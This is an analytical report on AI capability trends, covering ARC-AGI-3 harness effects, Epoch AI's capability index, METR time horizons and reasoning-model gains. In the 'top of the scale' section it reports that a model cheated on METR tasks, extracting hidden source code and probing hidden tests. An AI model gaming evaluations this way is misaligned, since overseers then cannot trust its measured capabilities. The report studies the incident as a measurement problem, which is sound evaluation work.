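| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

Changing the harness raised the best score by 37 points and lowered the cost. On the Standard harness, the maximum setting had the highest score and the lowest cost, possibly because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves to finish it. A regression of these scores on cost would make higher spending appear to lower scores. Thinking per move and spending per game are different variables here, and the single term g × log I can't represent both.

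OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the harness kept that reasoning and condensed the model's history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and its output tokens fell to about a sixth of what they had been.

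Comparing scores from different harnesses can create false trends. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol was tested on the Standard harness and Astra's score came from a different one. The gain is 92 points in that comparison but 55 points when both models use the Standard harness, so 40% of the apparent progress came from the change of harness.

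### What a comparable series needs

Scores from different years are comparable only if the evaluator uses the same harness and either gives every model the same budget or measures each model's score across a range of budgets.

A fixed token budget is the simplest choice. AISI capped its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens, partly because without the cap the models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. But a fixed budget understates what models can do, especially newer models. It also doesn't equalize compute, since a larger model does more arithmetic per token.

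Comparing models on a fixed money budget takes model size into account and shows what a buyer can get for a given sum. But prices are falling, so the same budget buys more inference every year, and a rising score at a fixed price can't isolate the returns to training compute. For long tasks, setting the budget as a fixed share of what a human would cost avoids penalising a model for attempting bigger jobs.

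Measuring a curve for each model costs more but gives a forecaster much more information. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting scores over a range of budgets, and using the same wide range for every model when tracking trends. A forecaster can then estimate b by comparing models at equal token counts, and estimate g for each model from the slope of its curve. The end of the curve shows whether the score levelled off before the budget ran out. With these estimates, forecasts can use separate growth rates for training compute and for tokens per answer, and include a case in which answers stop getting longer.

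## Did capability scores outrun training compute after o1, and when did the trend break?

Capability scores did outrun training compute. GPT-5 (August 2025) scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4 (March 2023) on Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI. The pretraining-era relationship between compute and capability accounts for only about five of those points. The date of the break is less clear. Researchers used a program to find the date and got April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Leading models without reasoning training also seem to have improved faster starting that spring.

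### Dating the break

The usual way to look for a break is to take the models that set a record when they came out and fit two straight lines that meet at a bend:

capability = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

Here t is the release date and t₀ is the date of the bend. The slope is b before the bend and b + c after it. A program tries many dates for t₀ and keeps the one that gives the smallest errors.

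Using this kind of fit, Ho, Denain and colleagues found that progress sped up in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, or 1.95 times the earlier rate. Epoch AI later repeated the analysis on the ECI's own scale, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 had set records. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024, with progress of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it. The two results don't confirm each other much, because the analyses used nearly the same method on many of the same models.

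Ho, Denain and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data in which progress never sped up, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If an acceleration was as likely as not beforehand and the method never misses a real one, about 28% of detections would still be false. The method didn't detect an acceleration in the real data, since 1.95 falls just short of the team's twofold threshold.

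Epoch AI's version gives firmer evidence that the trend changed. It compared a bent line with a single straight one on AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise extra parameters, and the bent line did better on both. When Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models 2,000 times, the bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. It did not test a smooth exponential curve as an alternative. The size and date of the change are uncertain. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

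That whole interval falls before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. If the break did fall within it, reasoning models arrived too late to have caused it.

In September 2026, Epoch AI drew separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The scores of leading reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, while those of leading non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line was at about 132.6, so the trend jumped by about 4.7 points as well as becoming steeper.

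This jump could explain the early date. The two lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards. A fit whose lines must meet can't represent a jump, so it will tend to put the bend some months too early, even if nothing changed until September. So an April bend is compatible with reasoning models having caused the break, but doesn't show that they did.

The reasoning line also closely matched one later score. Epoch AI fitted it to record-setting models up to June 2026, and it gave about 165.5 for early September. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month. The non-reasoning line, extended just as far, gives about 145. Epoch AI re-estimates every score when new results come in, so a difference of a point between editions means little.

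### Eight curves and four measures

A bend and a jump are only two of the possible shapes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight, where y is the capability score, t is time in years and the other letters are fitted constants:

| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Steady progress throughout |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new slope for reasoning models |
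| Piecewise linear | One line, with or without a bend | Progress may change pace once |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration set by the exponent p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Growth that compounds |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at date t₀ |

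A curve with more constants nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the earliest data, predicted the scores that followed, then added one observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first training set ended in June 2024. Epoch AI chose in advance to rank the curves by their typical error on scores up to six months ahead.

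Epoch AI ran this test, called expanding-window cross-validation, on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes it built using item response theory. One index combined mathematics tests, including MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, and the other used WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, because several releases close together can look like faster progress. For example, one version used only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another filled in a value for every day between records. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

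Separating reasoning from non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On all three, reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

The split had an advantage over the other seven curves because it used Epoch AI's labels for which models were reasoning models. No forecaster had that label before September 2024, so the split's success supports its description of what happened but doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted the change. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. Six months is also too short for a quadratic and a pair of straight lines to diverge much.

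WeirdML V2, by contrast, showed no sign of a break, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't aimed their RL at the benchmark's conditions, which give a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. That explanation fits the result, but Epoch AI offered it afterward. WeirdML also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real break.

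Epoch AI notes two other limits to its finding. Within a few months, developers used more RL after pretraining, let models spend more compute on each answer and trained them to write out their reasoning, so "reasoning" refers to several changes. The three measures that showed acceleration also focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so the acceleration may be smaller in other areas.

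### The same model with and without reasoning training

Comparing pairs of closely related models avoids some of these problems, since both models face similar tests at about the same time. Epoch AI's ECI table contains several such pairs. The last column below shows each gap divided by the slope of the non-reasoning trend, which is 6.4 points a year before rounding.

| Pair | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gap | Years of the older trend |
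|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 versions | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking | 140.6 | 146.1 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 135.8 | 136.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In the first three pairs, reasoning added roughly a year of progress at the older pace, or eight to ten months if that pace was 8.3 points a year, as in the bent-line fit. The two models' 90% ranges don't overlap in any of these pairs. They overlap almost completely in the Gemini pair, so reasoning training did not automatically produce a large gain. Google's reasoning model was an early version, from January 2025.

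None of the pairs is a clean experiment. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, released its two models four months apart, and other improvements in that time probably explain some of the gap. The DeepSeek gap may be too small, because V3 was trained partly on answers from an early version of R1. The same could be true of Qwen3 if Alibaba trained the ordinary version on answers from reasoning models, as developers often do.

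In March 2025, DeepSeek updated V3, which still answered without a long chain of thought. The update scored 137.1, four points above the original, with the same estimated training compute in Epoch AI's data. That closed 60% of the gap between the original and R1. DeepSeek probably used R1's answers or training methods. If so, the ordinary model's index score includes gains that began in reasoning training.

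These pairs support the one-off jump but are much weaker evidence for the steeper slope that followed. By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above an extension of the non-reasoning line, and the original jump accounted for 4.7 of those points, or about a quarter. The rest came from the faster improvement of reasoning models after the jump, which could reflect larger RL budgets, longer answers, better pretrained models or a combination.

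### What happened to training compute

The compute estimates have to be converted to ECI points before they can be compared with ECI scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.84 units apart on the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, so one unit is about 24 points. In the pretraining era, a tenfold increase in training compute corresponded to 0.39 units, so it should add about 9 ECI points.

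Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for some of the models look like this:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 146.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.7 |
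| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |

GPT-5 used about three times as much compute as GPT-4. Under the pretraining-era relationship, that should have added four to five points, but GPT-5 scored 24 points higher. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is rough, ranging from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but even the top of that range would explain only about nine points. R1 used 18% more compute than V3, which should have added less than one point, and gained 6.6.

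Better algorithms were already raising effective compute before o1, so reasoning doesn't explain all of the shortfall. Comparing models that OpenAI released close together helps show what reasoning added.

GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model without reasoning training, came out in February 2025 and scored 137.6. OpenAI had released o1 two months earlier, and it scored 142.7. The 90% ranges of the two scores don't overlap, so o1 was almost certainly more capable on this index, even though it was probably built on the much smaller GPT-4o with far less pretraining.

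OpenAI hasn't published the compute for any of these models, so outsiders can't say exactly how much more GPT-4.5 used. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but it inferred that figure from the model's benchmark scores, so the figure is weak evidence for comparing compute with scores. GPT-5 provides better evidence because it used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If the central estimate for GPT-5 is right, GPT-4.5 used more than 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

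More pretraining still helped. GPT-4.5 scored about eight points higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Under the old relationship, a gain of that size takes about eight times the compute, which is a plausible increase for a model so much larger, although better methods may also have contributed. GPT-4.5 was also two points above the non-reasoning trend for its release date. However, OpenAI had found a way to get a larger gain with less compute.

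GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, released less than six months earlier, but used less training compute. Extrapolating from these two models alone would therefore predict lower scores with more compute. A September 2025 analysis by Edelman, Denain and colleagues, listed on the *AI software progress* page, attributes GPT-5's lower training compute to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model.

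Comparisons between companies don't fit the old relationship either. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored three points lower. Within OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b scored three points higher than GPT-4.5 with less than a tenth of the compute, assuming GPT-4.5 used at least as much as the central estimate for GPT-5. The compute figure for Grok 4 is particularly uncertain because Epoch AI had to guess how much RL xAI used, though its guesses for total compute differ by less than a factor of two.

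### Ordinary models sped up too

Models without reasoning training also appear to have improved faster after April 2024, which suggests that reasoning training alone didn't break the trend. The best non-reasoning score rose about 1 point a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 (127.6), then about 11 points a year up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 (137.6). The non-reasoning slope of 6 points a year is an average over these two periods.

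The faster pace among non-reasoning models also continued after Epoch AI's trend line for them ends. For simplicity, Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, including the original Kimi K2, which doesn't write a long chain of thought. Kimi K2 scored 140.6 in July 2025. If it is counted as a non-reasoning model, that group gained about 10 points a year from April 2024.

The flat year may not be real, though. GPT-4's 90% range runs from 120.8 to 130.1, far wider than the 1.4 points between it and GPT-4 Turbo. Epoch AI also lists a June 2023 version of GPT-4 at only 121.9. Measured from that version, progress up to April 2024 would have been about 7 points a year instead of 1, and most of the contrast would disappear.

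The estimate for the steep year is only slightly more certain. Using the least favourable ends of the ranges for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.5 gives 7 points a year, and using the most favourable ends gives more than 18. Both errors are unlikely to be that large and in opposite directions, so the true range is narrower.

Progress may also have slowed temporarily after GPT-4, rather than reaching a new pace in 2024. In Epoch AI's earlier edition, the best score rose about seven points between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 a year later. An acceleration measured from the slow year after GPT-4 partly reflects a return to that earlier rate.

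Ordinary models were already improving at the faster pace before any developer could have trained them on o1's outputs. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro of 24 September 2024 came out 12 days after o1-preview and scored 132.7. That is five points above GPT-4 Turbo in less than six months, again a pace of about 11 points a year. Developers could later have trained ordinary models on the outputs of o1 and its successors, as DeepSeek did with R1, so reasoning training might indirectly account for much of the progress in early 2025.

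Distillation from larger unreleased models is another possible explanation, since it lets a developer get more capability from a given amount of compute. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading model in the summer of 2024, did not involve a larger or more expensive model in any way. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about 30% more than GPT-4, yet it scored almost four points higher.

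The remaining explanations are better training data and early, unadvertised RL, perhaps on code. Both are plausible, and outsiders can't separate their effects because the companies published so little about either. If early RL was the main cause, companies were already using the methods behind reasoning models to train models that Epoch AI counts as non-reasoning, and the break has no single date. If the cause was better data, classifying models as reasoning or non-reasoning doesn't capture this source of the acceleration.

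The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a change in the tests could produce an apparent acceleration, because people design benchmarks around what current models can and can't do. METR's time horizon also shows a break in 2024, but the essay argues that both measures may have this flaw, in which case neither corroborates the other. WeirdML shows no break, which gives the argument some support.

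However, a measurement artefact is a poor explanation for the gap between GPT-4.5 and o1, because the two models came out less than three months apart and Epoch AI placed them on the same scale. The tests may exaggerate the gap by favouring mathematics and code, but changes in the tests over time can't have created it. The measurement objection is much stronger against the slopes, which depend on comparing models released years apart, and against treating any single index as a measure of general ability.

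Pretraining loss would offer a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks. The blogger thezvi says in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published a measure of its base models' perplexity over time. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and base models have not yet had any reasoning training. If perplexity began to fall faster in the spring of 2024, better pretraining or better data helped to break the trend. A steady decline would suggest that the break came from later stages of training, at least at OpenAI.

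## Does one exponential still describe the length of tasks AI can do?

A single exponential no longer describes METR's time horizons well. The horizon doubled about every seven months on average from 2019 to 2025, but about every three months from 2024 on. On a log scale, a line with a bend in spring 2024 fits the data better than a straight one. Since early 2026, the leading models have come so close to the limit of METR's tasks that nobody can measure the current pace reliably.

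### The doubling time depends on the starting year

Kwa and colleagues reported the seven-month doubling time in March 2025. They also noticed that models released since 2024 had improved faster, with task length doubling every three to five months, but they based that figure on only about six models.

In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on its larger suite of tasks and calculated the doubling time from three starting years:

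| Fit starts in | Doubling time, older suite (170 tasks) | Doubling time, newer suite (228 tasks) | Growth per year, newer suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

All three fits include the same recent models. The results differ because each starting year gives a different weight to the slow and fast periods. When points are evenly spaced, the slope of a least-squares line is an average of the slopes along the way, and the middle of the period counts most. If the trend bends after a share u of the period, the weight on the later slope is

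1 − 3u² + 2u³

The starting year of a fit determines how much of the pretraining era goes into the average. If the bend came in late April 2024 and the last model is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the later slope gets 14% of the weight in a fit that starts in 2019, 63% in one that starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, and nearly all of it in one that starts in 2024. METR's models bunch together in recent years, which raises the 14% figure somewhat. Even so, the recent pace could more than double while the headline doubling time stayed near seven months.

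The estimated doubling time depends heavily on whether the fit starts in 2023 or 2024, because time horizons grew little in the year after GPT-4. On the newer suite, GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023, a November 2023 version reached 3.6, and GPT-4o reached about 5 in May 2024. That is half a doubling in 14 months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes 18 months later, which is six doublings, or one every three months.

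Doubling times measured over shorter windows also differ. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Both recent figures are longer than the 109 days that METR got on its older suite for the period since 2024. Growth measured from the end of 2023 includes several months in which the horizon hardly moved, which may explain part of the difference.

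Recent progress has also been fast on tasks that METR didn't choose. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, applied METR's formula to 50 computational mathematics problems and found that the length of tasks record-setting models can do doubled about every 75 days.

### Values from different versions don't mix

METR's change of task suite made progress look faster. Its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled every 188 days on the older suite and every 148 days on the newer one, for the same models and dates. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

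The newer suite's figure for 2019 onwards combines old and new values, because METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The new suite lowered GPT-4's value by roughly 0.6 to 1.2 doublings while its predecessors' values stayed the same, which flattens the first part of the curve and steepens the second. If the new tasks would have lowered GPT-3.5 as well, some of the extra bend is an artefact of combining the two sets of values. That can't explain the whole bend, since the older suite also gave a much shorter doubling time from 2024 than from 2019.

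On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical program. A research note by METR (2026) explains that the program should have chosen the success curve that best fits each model's results. Instead it maximised

C × (fit to the results) − β²

with C set to 10. Here β is the steepness of the curve, so the second term penalised steep curves and made them all too shallow. For a strong model, most of the tasks are shorter than its horizon. A shallower curve that still matches the successes on those tasks crosses 50% further out, so the estimated horizon is too long. For a weak model the error runs the other way. METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

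A chart that mixes corrected and uncorrected values misstates the growth between them. Claude Opus 4.6 has a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, about 2.2 times Claude Opus 4.5's uncorrected 5 hours 20 minutes. If the correction lowered the older model's value by the full 20%, the true ratio would be 2.8. The original error matters much less when all the values come from the same version, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling and there are six doublings between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5.

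### Wrong task lengths shift the line more than they tilt it

METR's human times are rough, but most errors in them barely affect the doubling time. Suppose the true time for a task is c × (recorded time)^(1+γ), where c and γ are constants. The logarithm of the horizon then becomes

log h_true = log c + (1 + γ) × log h

The factor c scales every model's task length by the same proportion, so the doubling time stays the same. Only γ, an error that grows or shrinks with task length, changes the doubling time.

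The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this on METR's data by treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3.

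The analysis couldn't rule out a γ-type error. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and the true horizon has grown faster than the chart shows.

Random errors in task length have a different effect at the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest listed times probably include many whose length METR overestimated. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. Correcting for the overestimates could cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, although METR calls this estimate very uncertain. A 36% cut equals about two months of progress at the recent pace. The correction hardly changes the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so these errors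 can't explain a bend in 2024.

### A bend that came before o1

In a post on an online forum, an independent analyst tested for the bend. The analyst plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date for record-setting models, then fitted both a straight line and two joined segments. The two segments did better on BIC. To see where the bend would fall with different subsets of the data, the analyst deleted a random 20% of the models and refitted the lines, repeating this a few thousand times.

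The median date for the bend was late April 2024, and half the dates fell between late February and early May. The 5th percentile was the start of 2023 and the 95th was about 11 May 2024, so nearly all the fits put the bend at least four months before OpenAI released o1-preview. As with the ECI, this timing weakens the case that reasoning models caused the faster pace. Several models that don't write a long chain of thought also lie on the faster part of the line.

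The date may be less certain than it looks. Deleting a fifth of the data tests only part of the uncertainty. For a simple average, it produces about half the spread that a fresh sample would. The fits also treat each horizon as exact, although METR's range is 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 to 10 minutes for GPT-4o. The 95th percentile of the estimated date almost coincides with GPT-4o's release on 13 May, which suggests that one or two models largely determine the possible dates for the bend. As with Epoch AI's index, a sudden jump in September would shift the estimated bend earlier.

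The analyst addressed the problem by fitting separate lines to models with and without a chain of thought, this time including models that had not set records. The analyst considered the result good evidence that chain of thought caused the change, but acknowledged that developers may have scaled up RL at the same time. Epoch AI compared eight curves and also found that separating the two groups gave the best predictions of METR's horizons.

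This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nearly all the models with a chain of thought came later. If something else had sped up all AI progress in 2024, those models would still have the steeper line. A better test would compare both kinds of model released in the same months, but leading developers soon stopped releasing their best models without reasoning training.

Other readers favoured early RL on code or cleaner training data, which are also the two explanations still open for the ECI. Some had suspected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software engineering for its time, was trained with such RL. Early RL explains METR's data better than it explains a broad index, because METR's tasks are mostly software and the effects of such training would appear there early.

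It is also unclear whether the trend has one sharp bend or has curved upwards throughout. On its tracker, METR defends the exponential on the grounds that, for models up to March 2025, it fitted far better than a linear or hyperbolic curve, but that comparison didn't include a bent line. A separate reanalysis of the newer suite, with models up to December 2025, found that a steady exponential, two accelerating curves and one that levels off all fitted about equally well. Those data start in 2023, so they contain almost nothing from before the suspected break.

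### Do tasks of 2 to 30 minutes explain the bend?

The bend could also come from the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks, starting from a version of METR's formula in which every AI has the same slope:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂ t

Here α is the AI's ability, β is the shared slope and t is the human time. METR had already found that this version predicts results on unseen tasks better than one with a separate slope for each AI.

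Nguyen and Fithian then replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data that never slopes downwards. The curve converts human time into difficulty for an AI. In the fuller of their two models, a task can also be harder or easier than the curve predicts, and tasks from the same family tend to differ from it in the same direction.

The fuller model also accounts for an AI's tendency to get similar results when it repeats a task. If the runs were independent, about 60% of sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%, so running one task eight times provides much less information than running eight different tasks.

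The formulas were compared by hiding about a fifth of the 79 task families at a time and predicting the hidden results. Both alternatives to the straight-line formula were more accurate than it on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual AIs, though, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

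Nguyen and Fithian's curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability there moves the 50% point across many minutes of human time. The horizon could therefore have risen sharply as the leading models crossed this range, even if the pace of AI progress didn't change. Nguyen and Fithian don't discuss the 2024 break or dispute the exponential growth, but this idea can be checked against their data.

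The flat range does not explain the fast growth that came afterwards. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, entirely above the flat range. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 113 days. Both horizon estimates have wide error ranges, but 113 days is still far below the full series' doubling time of 196 days. The flat range accounts for at most 2.6 of the six doublings between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5.

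There is a stronger reason to think the flat range explains little of the bend in METR's published chart. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities, α, directly against release date, without converting them into human time. After a simple rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from their own model did. Each AI's estimated ability depends on its results across the whole suite, so the flat range has little influence on it. METR's straight-line formula therefore seems to give a measure of ability, expressed in minutes.

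With an R² of 0.996, the bend in METR's chart must appear in the abilities too. If the horizons have a standard deviation of three doublings, the typical gap between the two sets of values is about a fifth of a doubling. The bend is much larger than that, since two years at the faster pace add about 4.5 more doublings than two years at the slower one.

Within the flat range, growth in the time horizon overstates growth in ability. A jump from a 4-minute to a 15-minute horizon in 2024 was a real but modest gain, smaller than the fourfold increase suggests. The same problem could return with longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily with the logarithm of human time beyond the present range.

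### The top of the scale

METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, and according to the tracker, values above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview was added to the chart in May with a horizon of at least 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 95% interval for that estimate runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours.

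With so few long tasks, results on the short ones can distort the estimated horizon. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a strong model fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes shallower. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

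A handful of long tasks can affect the estimate just as much. Without the tasks that METR has made public, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

The pace also depends on how reliable the model has to be. METR calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time from the same curve:

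80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues reported about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, roughly a quarter of its 50% horizon at the time. Taken at face value, the 80% horizon doubled about every five months between the two models, while the 50% horizon doubled about every three. But the comparison mixes versions of METR's method, and the failures on short tasks lower the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6. In METR's altered data, that horizon rose to over two hours. The 80% and 50% horizons may therefore have grown at more similar rates than these figures suggest.

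The clearest case of the scale breaking down is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The horizon depends on how METR scores these runs:

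| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond competing models.

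The highest value is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is more than a year of progress even at the faster pace. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours about four and a half months earlier. Since then, growth had stopped if the first value is right, the horizon had doubled about every 55 days if the second is right, and it had doubled about every month if the third is right. This data point is therefore too uncertain to decide between one exponential and two.

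*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents METR's new evaluations of public models. METR has also extended the suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. The article reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while work that needs judgement lags behind coding. The longer tasks let the suite measure longer horizons, but the results should be treated as a new series. The previous enlargement of the suite raised the same GPT-5 model's measured horizon by 55%, so joining the new values to the old chart could create a bend in the trend or hide one.

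The pace may already have changed again. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation, published on 5 November, of AI research inside Anthropic. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues instead that the length of real research tasks that AI can do inside OpenAI has grown much more slowly than METR's curve implies. If the acceleration at Anthropic also shows up in time horizons, a trend line starting in 2024 will average two different rates, as the line from 2019 does.

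## Do the gains reach tasks that cannot be checked automatically?

METR's time horizons and most of the tests behind the ECI use tasks that a program can score, which are also the easiest tasks for developers to train on. As reasoning models have arrived, work that needs a human judge has also clearly improved, but probably more slowly. An index mostly of mathematics and code can therefore start to rise faster even if models' other abilities keep improving at the old pace.

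### Why RL favours answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every practice answer, and R1-Zero generated more than five million answers in training. A program can check a mathematics or coding answer quickly and will give the same result every time. A person takes much longer to judge a short story or a piece of business advice, and two people may disagree. If a judge picks the better of two answers only 60% of the time, the other 40% of comparisons train the model toward the worse answer.

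Developers can instead use a second model as the judge, perhaps with a rubric (a list of points a good answer should contain). This makes training on open-ended tasks affordable, but the model being trained learns to satisfy the judge even where the judge is wrong.

OpenAI's 2025 work on the International Mathematical Olympiad included general techniques for improving models on hard-to-verify tasks, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that developers are also investing heavily in practice environments for particular industries. Both suggest that RL can spread beyond mathematics and code, but they are more evidence of effort than of results. Epoch AI expected the returns to stay higher on tasks that are easy to check.

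### Which benchmarks improved

Epoch AI compared the average scores of paired reasoning and non-reasoning models and found almost no gain on about 10% of benchmarks. On most of the others, the reasoning models were more than five percentage points ahead.

Reasoning models scored far above the trend for ordinary models on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. They barely exceeded it on GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photo was taken, or on a creative-writing benchmark by Lech Mazur. o1-preview reportedly had little advantage over GPT-4o on some natural-language tasks, including personal writing and editing.

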